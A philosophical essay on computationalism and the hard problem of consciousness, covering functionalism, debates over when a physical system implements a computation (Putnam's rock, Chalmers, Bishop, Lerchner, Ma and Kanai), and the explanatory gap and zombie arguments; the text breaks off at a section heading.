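# Computationalism, the hard problem of consciousness, and the objection that matter is just as unexplained

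## Computation, experience and matter: the terms of the dispute

Computationalism, also called computational functionalism, is the view that the computation a system carries out determines its mental states, including experience, whatever the system is made of. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor gave it its modern form in the 1960s. It is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems could be conscious. Its best-known difficulty is the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why and how experience accompanies physical or computational processes at all. Critics count the lack of an answer against computationalism. One reply, the objection from matter, is that matter is just as unexplained as experience, yet nobody rejects physics for that reason.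 Whether this reply works depends a good deal on what computationalists claim.

### Computation and functional states

A small table can specify a computation completely. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives the example of a machine with two internal states, S1 and S2, that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s.

| Current state | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
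| S1 | 1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | "Even" | S1 |

Starting in S1 and receiving three 1s, the machine prints "Odd", then "Even", then "Odd" again, and ends in S2. The table doesn't specify what S1 is physically, so it could be the position of a gear or the charge on a component. A state is S1 only because of its place in the pattern, in which a 1 received in that state leads to "Odd" and to a second state, and a 1 received in the second state leads to "Even" and back to the first. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, has a similar table. The machine reads symbols from a tape, and for each combination of state and symbol the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Philosophers say that a physical system implements such a computation when it really carries it out, though they disagree about what implementation requires.

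Functionalists treat mental states in the way Block treats S1. What makes a state a pain, on their view, is what causes it and what it causes, including its effects on other mental states. Block illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory on which sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and a cry of "ouch". The definition that results is:

x is in pain = ∃P ∃Q (sitting on a tack causes P; P causes Q and the cry "ouch"; x is in P)

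The symbol ∃P means "there is a property P", and Q replaces "anxiety". No mental word remains on the right-hand side. A serious psychological theory would contain many more mental terms, but we would still replace each with a variable and define pain as the state that fills the place where the word "pain" was. Only the inputs and outputs would then connect the structure to the world.

The behaviorists had also wanted to define the mind without mental vocabulary. They identified pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways, so they could not account for pain that never shows. Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it. A behaviorist has to conclude that they are not in pain, whereas a functionalist can point to inner states that still register the damage and produce a desire for it to stop.

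Since a functional definition does not mention the material, different materials can satisfy it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, made it central to his case against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in when they are in pain, and that no physically possible creature could be in if it were incapable of pain. Putnam included molluscs because he took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. The defender must then do the same for every other psychological state. If hunger, for example, had one physical correlate in the octopus and another in the mammal, the theory would be false. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case would be found. He allowed that evolution might have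 given both animals the same physical correlates, since they developed nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells.

Putnam proposed that an octopus and a mammal in pain share a functional organization. Similar behavior in two systems is a much stronger reason to suspect similar organization than similar chemistry. To make this precise, he described organisms as probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has a table like the one above, except that it gives probabilities for the next state and the resulting movements for each combination of internal state and sensory input. On this account, to be capable of pain is to have the right kind of table, and to be in pain is to receive certain inputs while having it. Putnam could say only roughly that the right kind would include something like a set of preferences, a capacity to learn from experience, and sensors for bodily damage whose signals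 rank very low among those preferences. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis about what pain is, not a claim about what the word means.

This step took functionalism to the idea that the mind is a computation, but multiple realizability is not enough to support it. Hearts are also multiply realizable, since anything that pumps blood is a heart, yet pumping is not a computation. Chandaria and colleagues argue that, similarly, a biological functionalist can accept that pain is defined by its role and still hold that this role consists partly of effects on hormones and bodily regulation, which data processing alone would not have. The computationalist has to add that the relevant roles are computational. The octopus argument does not establish this, and all of its evidence is behavioral.

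Computationalism is also distinct from physicalism, the thesis that every concrete thing is physical or depends wholly on the physical, so that the physical facts fix all the facts. Most functionalists have been physicalists, but Putnam remarked that a body together with a soul, if there are such things, could be a probabilistic automaton.

### Experience and the hard problem

The word "consciousness" covers several phenomena, and this dispute is about conscious experience. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gave the definition most philosophers now use, on which an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. There is something it is like to see red, smell mothballs or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a teacup. Philosophers also call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from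 the availability of information for reasoning and report.

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, divided the questions about consciousness into easy problems and a hard one. The easy problems include how a system discriminates between stimuli and reacts to them, how it reports on its own internal states, and how wakefulness differs from sleep. Chalmers called these problems easy because researchers know what an answer would look like, though he expected the details to take a century or two of difficult work. Explaining how people report their internal states, for instance, requires finding the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available for speech. The mechanism may be described in neural or computational terms, and finding it would solve most of the problem.

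The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. A person's visual system discriminates between wavelengths of light, and the person sees deep blue. The ear and brain process a vibration in the air, and the person hears middle C. One can describe this processing in as much detail as one likes and still ask why there is something it is like to undergo it. Joseph Levine introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" in 1983 for the apparent impossibility of deriving the facts about experience from the physical or computational facts. Chalmers argues that no account of structure and function could close the gap. Illusionists reply that experience, as philosophers describe it, only seems to exist, so there is no gap to close.

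### Sufficing, constituting and explaining

A computationalist may be making any of three claims about experience, and much of the argument over the hard problem fails to distinguish them. If researchers found the program that corresponds to a toothache, the first claim would be that anything running that program has a toothache. The second would be that a toothache consists in running the program, and is not a further state that the program produces or accompanies. The third and most ambitious would be that someone who fully understood the program could see why running it hurts.

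Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, drew part of this distinction in his first footnote. He addressed only the conditions that a physical system must meet to have a mind, and remarked that one might discover those conditions and still be puzzled about how subjective states arise from them. He called making the connection intelligible a further problem "of another order of magnitude". He then formulated a condition for the computational theory, which is that for any type of experience there must be a program, a tape state and a sequence of machine states such that any machine that goes through that sequence on that tape supports the experience for as long as the computation lasts. The condition requires only that the computation be sufficient for the experience, so a person could know that it is true, and know the program, without any idea why it is true.

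The claim that running a program is sufficient for experience has a weaker and a stronger version. On the weaker version, running the program guarantees a toothache only given the laws of nature, just as mass guarantees gravitational attraction, so a world with different laws could contain the program without the pain. On the stronger version, running the program guarantees a toothache in every possible world, whatever its laws. Physicalists need the stronger version, because the weaker one allows a world physically identical to ours to differ in experience.

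Chalmers, who named the hard problem, accepts the weaker version. He thinks that experience is a basic feature of the world, tied to physical processes by laws of its own. One principle he proposes, organizational invariance, holds that two systems with the same fine-grained causal organization have the same experiences. His paper *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* defends computational sufficiency, the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. He therefore agrees with the computationalists that computation and experience go together, in silicon as much as in neurons, but he denies that the computation explains the experience.

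The claim about what experience consists in goes back to Putnam, who compared it with the discovery that light is electromagnetic radiation. If physicists had said only that light always accompanies electromagnetic radiation, it would have been fair to ask what light is, if it is something else, and what makes it accompany the radiation. Saying that light is the radiation rules out both questions. Putnam wanted the claim that pain is a functional state to rule out the question of why pain always comes with that state. If he is right, there is nothing left to explain, because the pain and the state are the same thing.

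An identity excludes such questions only if there are grounds for accepting it, and the two sides disagree about whether the usual grounds suffice for experience. Putnam defended the identification on ordinary scientific grounds: it lets one derive psychological laws, explains pain behavior and leads to fruitful questions. Chalmers answers that even if experience is physical in some such sense, the principles connecting it with physical processes cannot be derived from physics. A theorist would have to accept them as basic, and the explanatory gap would remain. One can therefore hold that experience consists in computation while admitting that nobody can see why it does.

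Chandaria and colleagues build their framework on a similar separation. They set the hard problem aside and pursue what they call the mapping problem: finding out which features of a system's organization go with which experiences. Physicalists, panpsychists (who hold that mind-like properties are everywhere in nature) and many dualists can all work on it together, provided that a mapping exists and investigators can discover it. With a complete solution, they would know which systems have experiences. The solution could confirm that a given computation suffices for a toothache, and a dualist who believes in psychophysical laws could accept all of it.

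The hard problem bears most directly on the claim that computation makes experience intelligible. It counts against the claim that experience consists in computation only if a gap in what people can explain implies a gap in the world itself, and that inference is disputed. It least threatens the claim that computation is sufficient for experience by natural law, which Chalmers accepts even though he presses the hard problem.

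### The objection from matter

In its plainest form, the objection is that computationalism should not be rejected just because computationalists cannot say why there is experience. Nobody can say why there is matter, or what matter is in itself, and nobody treats this as a reason to reject physics.

Chalmers makes a similar argument in his 1995 paper, but for a different purpose. He concedes that a theory that takes experience as basic does not explain why experience exists, but notes that physics does not explain why matter exists either, and no one counts this against theories of matter. Every theory has to take something as given, and physicists do not try to explain mass or space-time in terms of anything simpler. But Chalmers is defending a proposal to treat experience as fundamental too, which most computationalists do not want to do. They expect experience to come with the computation,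 and the computation to come with the arrangement of the parts. It is an open question whether they are entitled to leave experience unexplained, as physicists do with what is fundamental.

The phrase "matter is unexplained" can mean either that nobody knows why matter exists or that nobody knows what it is. Not knowing why anything exists would be a problem for every theory equally. Not knowing what matter is would be a more specific problem. Physics describes matter's structure and behavior, but some philosophers hold that this leaves its intrinsic nature unknown, which they call the hard problem of matter. The comparison with consciousness works only if this problem is similar enough to the problem of explaining experience. Its relevance also depends on which computationalist claim it is meant to defend. A reply that defends the claim that computation is sufficient for experience may not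 support the claim that computation explains experience, and the sufficiency claim may not have needed defending.

Finally, the two puzzles may be connected. Russellian monists think that the unknown nature of matter accounts for experience. If they are right, the answer to the hard problem could lie in what matter is. That would be a difficulty for computationalism, which holds that what a system is made of makes no difference to whether it is conscious, as long as it performs the right computation.

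## When a physical system counts as carrying out a computation

If a toothache depends on which program a system is running, there has to be a fact about which program that is. Several philosophers deny that there is one. They hold that a machine computes only because somebody treats its states as symbols, much as a row of stones represents a sum only when somebody is counting with it. If they are right, computationalism is false, because computation that depends on an observer's mind cannot be what produces that mind. This problem comes before the hard problem, since there is little point in asking why a computation should feel like anything if nothing really carries out one computation rather than another.

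### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The simplest account of implementation requires only that a sequence of physical states match a sequence of abstract states. Let f assign an abstract state to each relevant physical state. The system implements the computation if, whenever a physical state p leads to a physical state p′, the rules of the computation lead from f(p) to f(p′). For instance, in a mechanical device that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s, f might assign S1 to one position of a gear and S2 to another. Each incoming 1 would then have to turn the gear from one position to the other.

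This account allows any choice of f. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam used that freedom to argue against the theory he had helped to found. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Suppose we watch a rock for four minutes. Putnam assumed that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. So if s1 is the collection of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on, none of these collections overlap. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock has run an automaton that alternates between A and B. If we instead define A as "s1 or s4", B as s2 and C as s3, the same rock has run a different automaton, which goes from A to B to C and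 back to A.

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| Under the first grouping | A | B | A | B |
| Under the second grouping | A | B | C | A |

The method works for any automaton without inputs and for a period of any length. Putnam's example ran from 12:00 to 12:07 and yielded the sequence ABABABA. He concluded that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings implements every such automaton. A rock would then have a mind if implementing the right automaton were enough for having one.

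The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion more briefly in 1990, when he argued that his wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word-processing program WordStar. He took this to mean that computation is no part of physics and that observers ascribe it to things. This goes further than Putnam's result, which would make computation too common to explain why some things have minds and others don't. If Searle is right, computation itself depends on minds.

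Chalmers does not rely on the obvious reply that "s1 or s3" is an arbitrary list rather than a real state. Whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, so that reply would need an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he doubts that a suitable one exists.

### Chalmers's conditions

His own objection concerns the words "leads to". In a working computer, one state reliably leads to another, and would have done so on other occasions too. The rock went from s1 to s2 under the particular light, temperature and vibration at the time. With a slightly different draft at the end of the first minute, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither A nor B. Putnam's mapping also covers only the states that occurred, but an automaton's table usually includes others, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

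Two machines with three bits each show why the unvisited states matter. At each step of machine 1, the first bit takes the opposite of the third bit's old value, the second bit takes the first bit's old value, and the third takes the second's. Machine 2 follows the same rules, except that if the first and third bits are both 0, the third bit stays 0.

| Present state | Next state in machine 1 | Next state in machine 2 |
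|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 011 | 011 |
| 011 | 001 | 001 |
| 001 | 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 101 | 100 |
| 101 | 010 | 010 |

Started at 000, both machines cycle through the first six rows in order, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But if a stray pulse put each of them into 010, machine 1 would alternate between 010 and 101 from then on, and machine 2 would return to the main cycle at the next step. A system that supports only the six visited transitions therefore implements neither machine in particular. The row for 101 is the same for both machines, but it still matters because some other machine could differ from machine 1 there. To implement machine 1, a system has to support all eight transitions, including two that may never occur.

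Even this requirement is too easy to meet. Chalmers defines a clock as a part that runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial as a part that stays wherever it is set. A rock with both could implement machine 1. While the dial is at 1, we map the clock's successive states to the six states of the main cycle, over and over. While the dial is at 2, we map them alternately to 010 and 101. All eight transitions now hold, because if the dial were moved to 2, the rock would alternate between 010 and 101, as the table requires. Chalmers proves this method works for every automaton without inputs, and he thinks most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial.

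Inputs make a mapping harder to find, because the same state must lead to different successors depending on the input, while a clock goes through the same states regardless. But a system that records its inputs ends up in a different physical state after each possible series of them, so a suitable mapping exists again. Chalmers imagines one program that always outputs zero, and another that does a long calculation to determine whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If a device running the first program is given a dial and a record of its inputs, then by this definition it also implements the second. Similarly, two people who behave alike would count as mentally alike if each carried a video camera and a dial, which is close to the behaviorism that functionalists had meant to replace.

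In all these cases the mapping treats a state as a single item without inner structure. Chalmers instead describes a state as a list of values, one for each part of the machine, and requires a separate region of the physical system for each part. He calls such a machine a combinatorial-state automaton. To implement machine 1, a system now needs three regions that can vary independently. If it is in 110 and something changes only the third region from 0 to 1, the next state must begin with 0, where it would otherwise have begun with 1. The rock with its clock and dial has no region for the third bit, so the whole clock has to advance to get from the state that stands for 110 to one that stands for 111.

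An arbitrary mapping would still be available if every part kept a record of the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Such a system would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers admits that his definition counts it as an implementation, though he thinks it should not. He suggests that the definition might also require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. Computationalists can disregard such systems as physically impossible if they hold only that the laws of nature connect computation with experience, but not if they hold that computation guarantees experience in every possible world.

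The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers with virtual memory move values from place to place. Still, the conditions are strong enough to counter Searle's example of a wall that runs WordStar. WordStar deletes a character when the user presses the delete key, and would do so whatever the document contained. Almost certainly, no mapping onto the wall's molecules preserves such dependencies.

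Most systems implement more than one automaton, so observers still have a small role in choosing which to describe. But Chalmers regards each description as objectively true or false. He accepts that a powerful computer running two suitable programs at once would have two minds, so a mind belongs to a system together with one of the automata it implements. In *computation implementation cognition*, Shagrir considers the possibility of multiple minds in one system a reason to doubt that computation is sufficient for having a mind.

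### Dancing with pixies

Mark Bishop, a researcher in cybernetics, thinks Chalmers's repair to the definition of computation cannot help with experience. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) considers a robot that supposedly has experiences because of its program during the time it is switched on. Once we know what the robot's sensors received in that time, its branching table reduces to a single sequence of states. He illustrates this with a wheel described by Alan Turing, which clicks through three positions unless a brake holds it. If the brake stays off, the wheel goes q1, q2, q3, q1 and so on. A counter such as a car's mileometer can match any such sequence under a mapping like Putnam's, and so can any open physical system. If going through the sequence were enough for the robot's experiences, they would occur everywhere in matter. Bishop calls this reduction to absurdity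 "Dancing with Pixies".

Bishop concedes that the counter reproduces only one run of the program and lacks the states that the robot would have entered if its input had been different, but he argues that those states cannot matter to experience. In his thought experiment, the robot R1 looks at a red square and keeps reporting its color. At each point where the program could have branched, a route that it did not take is deleted. Enough deletions produce a robot, R2, whose states follow one another in a fixed line. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must have changed somewhere in the series. Yet each robot differs from its predecessor only in lacking some states that neither of them entered. Bishop finds it implausible that removing unused states could change an experience, and he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same one.

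Chalmers objected that R2 has lost all sensitivity to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a case in which the link from R1's camera breaks and leaves the image of a red square permanently in its memory. Like R2, R1 would then report red whatever was in front of it, and Bishop thinks its experience would be unaffected. But this damage leaves the program's branches intact, so R1, unlike R2, would still respond if the image in memory changed. Chalmers argues similarly that people who have lost their senses still implement an automaton with inputs, because their brains would still respond to stimulation further in.

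Bishop's remaining argument rests on the strong intuition that an unused route cannot affect experience, an intuition Maudlin also relied on in 1989. If Chalmers is right about what computation requires, a computationalist has to say that two robots could have the same active processing but feel different things because of what one of them would have done in other circumstances. This is a difficulty for the claim that experience depends on computation, but it does not make the rock a computer, and Bishop himself claims only that the rock reproduces one run.

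### Mechanisms and interventions

By Chalmers's conditions, nearly everything implements some trivial automaton. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has proposed a narrower account, in which only certain mechanisms compute. As Ma and Kanai (2026) summarize it in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a computing mechanism has the function of manipulating certain physical states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on their material. Digestion would not qualify, because it depends on the chemistry of the food. On this account, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism determines which physical states are grouped under each. For example, if a circuit responds the same way to every voltage near 5 volts, those voltages count as one digit.

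Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, doubt that this removes the need for an observer. They cite a logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". They argue that appealing to evolution does not help, because natural selection favors a mechanism for what it does and does not single out one computational description of it. They acknowledge in a footnote that more complex systems have fewer consistent interpretations.

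The example is weaker than it looks because both readings describe the same table of voltages and differ only in which voltage gets which name. A gate with three levels would be a harder case. Suppose it gives a high output when both inputs are high, a low output when both are low, and a middle output otherwise. The gate computes AND if we group the middle level with the low one, and OR if we group it with the high one. These readings differ in their groupings as well as their names, and each holds for every setting of the inputs. On Piccinini's account, the rest of the circuit may determine which function the gate computes, for instance if the next component responds only to a high level. If nothing determines this, the gate has both patterns. No observer created either pattern, but a computationalist would have to say which one matters for experience or accept that both do.

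Causal abstraction expresses the requirement of reliable transitions in terms of experiments. One starts with a translation from detailed physical states to the variables of a simpler model. Every change that one can make to a variable in the model must correspond to some physical intervention. The model is a correct abstraction if two procedures always agree:

1. intervene on the physical system, let it run, and translate the result into the model;
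2. translate the physical state first, make the corresponding change in the model, and run the model.

When machine 1 is in state 110, we might raise the voltage in the third region so that it represents a 1. After one step, the physical state must translate to 011, the table's next state for 111. A recording of the machine's usual run would fail this test because altering one frame doesn't change the next.

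The translation between physical and computational states must be restricted, or the clock and dial will count as carrying out the computation. We could define "changing the third bit" as moving the whole clock to whichever state carries the right label, and every prediction would come out correct. Chalmers showed that his condition on parts becomes trivial in the same way if a part may correspond to an arbitrary set of states of the whole system. Both approaches therefore depend on a prior view about what the parts of a physical system are.

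### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that every such account, including Piccinini's, involves an observer. He calls this observer the mapmaker, an agent who has experiences, forms concepts from them and then assigns physical tokens to the concepts. He begins with the standard mapping f and asks where the abstract states come from.

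Lerchner gives the example of the concept "Red", which he says an agent acquires by having many experiences of red and extracting what they have in common. A clustering algorithm can group similar data points without having experiences, but Lerchner holds that such a group is only a dense region in a mathematical space, not a concept that anyone has. He concludes that the abstract states in the mapping exist only in an agent who is already conscious.

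Lerchner then distinguishes settling into a stable state, which he calls discretization, from treating that state as one of a fixed set of symbols, which he calls alphabetization. A transistor holds at 5 volts for physical reasons, but in his account only a mapmaker can treat that state as a "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. Lerchner infers that the course of a computation depends on the mapmaker's rules, not on the physics. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one key, the same melody played backward under another, and a stream of stock prices under a third, and nothing in the voltages makes any one of these readings the correct one.

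A logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the voltage represented nothing. Lerchner calls this vehicle causality, because only the physical properties of the token cause the switch. Under content causality, the gate would switch because of what the token means, for example because something hurts. He finds no content causality in a computer. But he holds that pain helps cause a person's report of pain, and that physical events have only physical causes. He concludes that pain must be a physical state with causal power of its own. In his view, manipulating symbols can simulate that state but cannot produce it, just as a processor that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. On the same grounds, he rejects the thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons.

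Computationalists assume that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. Lerchner holds that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. On his view, explaining consciousness by computation means explaining it by something that depends on it. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program.

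Lerchner may be right about how people acquire the concept of red, but an abstract state in a computation need not be a concept. S1 in the machine that tracks odd and even is not a thought about anything, and Chalmers's conditions require only that something physical occupy its place in the pattern. Lerchner's point about causes also applies to brains. A neuron fires because ions cross its membrane, and one could say that it would do so whatever its firing meant. Lerchner answers that pain in a living brain is itself part of the physical process. A computationalist can give the same answer about a processor and say that the pain consists in how the process is organized. To rule this out, Lerchner needs an independent reason to think that experience depends on physical constitution rather than organization, and the distinction between vehicle and content does not provide one.

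His case therefore depends on alphabetization, and in particular on the premise that deciding which physical differences count as differences of state is the same kind of act as naming the states.

### Labels and causal structure

In a June 2026 reply, Ma and Kanai dispute this premise. They grant that names depend on observers. Nothing in a series of voltages makes it Beethoven's Fifth rather than a list of stock prices, and any theory that tied experience to such interpretations would fail. But an investigator also has to decide where the system ends, which variables to use and which interventions to consider, and tests on the system can show that these decisions, unlike names, are wrong. Calling 5 volts "false" instead of "true" does not change the predictions an investigator makes about the circuit, but someone who places the third bit of a machine in the wrong component will predict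 effects that do not occur when an engineer alters that component.

Ma and Kanai argue that once the investigator has fixed the variables and interventions, the system's own behavior determines the appropriate level of detail. One candidate measure is effective information, which quantifies how well an intervention on the present state distinguishes between possible next states. Different observers who use the same measure and interventions on the same system should arrive at the same level. Lerchner's melody involves only a single series of states, so it does not count against this. A computing mechanism is an organized set of possible series, and most mappings that fit one of them will fail for the others. Chalmers made the same point earlier about Putnam's rock.

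Ma and Kanai propose two conditions for any computational property that might matter to consciousness. It must remain the same under every renaming that preserves the system's dynamics, and it must consist in variables that constrain one another in a way that interventions reveal. They apply these conditions to a Hopfield network, a simple network that settles into one of several stored patterns. If we disturb one unit slightly, the network corrects the error, and if the disturbance is large enough, it settles into a different pattern. Its behavior is the same whatever we call its units. A lookup table with the same outputs lacks this organization, and a bimetallic strip, which bends reliably with temperature, has too few variables to qualify.

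Bishop and Nasuto respond to an earlier statement of Kanai's position, which he had summed up in the slogan "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that a system's causal organization does not depend on observers, since one voltage constrains another whether or not anyone describes it. But they object that "the right organization" is a type, which many different systems can share. They argue that types are abstract and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to one.

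If this objection worked, it would count equally against Bishop and Nasuto's own theory. They believe that consciousness depends on metabolism, specifically on an organization in which the whole system produces and maintains each of its parts. That organization is also a type. Many organisms share it, and Bishop and Nasuto allow that an artificial system might. They say that each instance of consciousness is identical with a particular physical process, but they still need a general description to pick out the relevant processes. Storms and hearts are types as well, and they exist whether or not anyone classifies them.

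Their other objection does not depend on computation being relative to an observer. They argue that two systems could have the same causal organization although only one is alive and has something at stake in what happens to it. If experience requires having something at stake, computationalism is false because it picks out the wrong feature of the world. Ma and Kanai leave this possibility open. They note that simulated photosynthesis makes no glucose because glucose requires the actual chemistry, and that whether experience also requires particular chemistry is the point in dispute.

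The mapmaker argument therefore seems to depend on a false premise. Unlike a name, a grouping of physical states can prove wrong when somebody intervenes on the system. Lerchner is right that physics does not always supply a single grouping, as the three-level gate illustrates, but a system can have several computational patterns without needing an observer to have any.

The plurality still causes trouble for computationalists. Ma and Kanai concede that nothing in the system determines its boundary, its variables or the range of interventions, and that their account is independent of observers only once these have been reasonably chosen. This isn't a problem for most sciences. But whether a person has a toothache doesn't depend on an investigator's choice of variables, and if two equally good choices led to different answers about whether the person was in pain, a computationalist would need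 some further fact to decide between them. Chalmers can avoid the choice by accepting that every suitable pattern has its own mind, but then there would be more minds than most people would expect.

Ma and Kanai also set aside the hard problem and the explanatory gap. Their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a computational property to matter to consciousness. The Hopfield network meets them minimally but is not a plausible candidate for experience. Chalmers was equally cautious in 1996, when he called his account of implementation the easy half of the story. He said the harder half was to show that minds arise in virtue of the properties that a computational description captures.

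## Why a computational account seems to leave experience out

Suppose researchers knew exactly which computation a person's brain carries out during a toothache. They would have the complete table of states and could predict every wince and complaint. Many philosophers think that they still could not say why the tooth hurts, and that a more detailed table would not help. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

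1. A computational account gives only structure and function: which states a system has, what leads to them and what they lead to.
2. Only further facts about structure and function follow from facts about structure and function.
3. Facts about experience are not facts about structure and function.
4. So facts about experience do not follow from a computational account, and the account does not explain them.

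Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, makes a similar argument against physical accounts in general. He notes that it would refute physicalism if we added the premise that whatever has no physical explanation is not physical. The version above doesn't include that premise, and its conclusion is weaker.

The argument assumes that explaining something means showing how it follows from whatever explains it. Everyday explanations often do less. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, although most smokers never get it. But Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, defends the assumption for explanations in which a mechanism is meant to account for a capacity. If we can conceive of a creature that has the mechanism but lacks the capacity, we still don't know what distinguishes it from a creature that has both. Computationalists who say that the program makes the toothache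 intelligible offer this kind of explanation.

### From structure to more structure

The premise that a computational account gives only structure and function is nearly true by definition. The table for Block's odd-and-even machine contains only states, inputs, outputs and transitions. Some functionalists extend the description to the surroundings, so that a state counts as seeing red partly because ripe tomatoes cause it. Block calls these "long-arm" roles, in contrast to roles that stop at the skin (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*). Long-arm roles add causes and relations to the account, but these are still facts about structure and function.

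The premise that only structure follows from structure needs more careful wording, because it has trivial logical exceptions. If a machine is in S1, it follows that the machine is in S1 or somebody has a toothache, but we learn nothing about toothaches from this. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers found a less trivial problem in Chalmers's version. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but he defines spatial terms by the spatial experiences that things cause, so these truths already involve experience. Roelofs argues in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the premise avoids the problem and is not ad hoc. The problem affects computational accounts less, since a table of states need not mention space.

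Some words for structural facts, such as "gene", don't sound structural. Someone with a complete description of the molecules in a cell could work out which of them transmit hereditary characteristics, and therefore which are the genes. If "toothache" were a word of this kind, facts about toothaches would follow from the table. The argument therefore depends on the premise that facts about experience are not structural facts under another name.

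### Water, heat and pain

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, supported that premise by comparing pain with heat. Heat makes mercury expand and some gases rise, and physics explains how the motion of molecules does this. That explanation leaves out nothing about heat except the feeling of warmth, which raises the same problem as pain. Pain also has a causal role. A sharp object breaks the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite C-fibers (a type of nerve fiber that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever neuroscience eventually finds), and the person pulls away. This explains what pain does, but Levine thought it leaves out why pain feels the way it does, because nothing about C-fibers fits that feeling better than another. He said the same of functional states, because we can still ask why a state that does this job feels that way.

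His later paper uses the boiling point of water as an example. Fast-moving H2O molecules near the surface escape the forces that hold the liquid together. Heating the liquid gives more of them enough energy to escape, which raises the vapor pressure. When the vapor pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere, large bubbles form and burst at the surface, which is what boiling is. Someone who understands this in enough detail cannot coherently imagine H2O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level, as long as the rest of chemistry stays the same. Although some other substance might have behaved like water, H2O could not have behaved differently. But we can imagine pain without C-fibers firing, or the reverse.

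Levine attributes the difference to our concepts. To explain boiling, we first identify the causal role that the word refers to, then look for the mechanism that fills it. But we pick out pain by how it feels, so finding the mechanism that fills its causal role leaves part of the concept unexplained. Levine admits that he has no theory of concepts to support this. If everything we believe about water's causal role is part of our concept of water, then each discovery about water changes the concept. If only some of those beliefs are part of it, he does not know how to say which ones.

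### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious being that behaves exactly as the original does but has no experience. It would complain of a toothache without feeling pain. Almost nobody thinks zombies exist, but philosophers ask whether the description contains a contradiction, as it would if the pain of a toothache followed from structure and function in the way that boiling does. Many of them can't find a contradiction. A critic of computationalism need only describe, without contradiction, a duplicate that runs the same program but has no experience, whatever it is made of.

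Chalmers uses zombies to reach a stronger conclusion. In his argument, P stands for all the microphysical truths about the universe, and Q stands for some truth about experience, such as that a certain person has a toothache.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible, meaning that there could have been such a world.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.

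If P is instead a complete description of the computation, the conclusion is that in some possible world the program runs without the toothache. But Chalmers thinks that zombies probably cannot exist under our laws of nature.

Critics object mainly to the step from conceivable to possible. Nobody can know without investigation that gold has the atomic number 79, so a different number is conceivable, yet nothing with a different number could have been gold. Saul Kripke replied that people who believe they are imagining gold with a different number are really imagining another substance that looks and behaves like gold, and such a substance is possible. We can't redescribe pain in the same way, since a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. Levine accepts this contrast but denies that it settles what is possible. Kripke has to assume that a sufficiently clear idea reveals how the world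 could have been, and Levine sees no guarantee of that. Chalmers answers that in Kripke's examples we always imagine something possible, even if we misdescribe it, so a physicalist has to make an exception for experience. Galen Strawson doubts that we know enough about matter to be sure we are imagining a full physical duplicate.

Levine's position seems safer, but it helps computationalists only with the question of what is possible. If we understood why running the program hurts, we would see why a duplicate could not run it and feel nothing.

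### Block's nation and Searle's room

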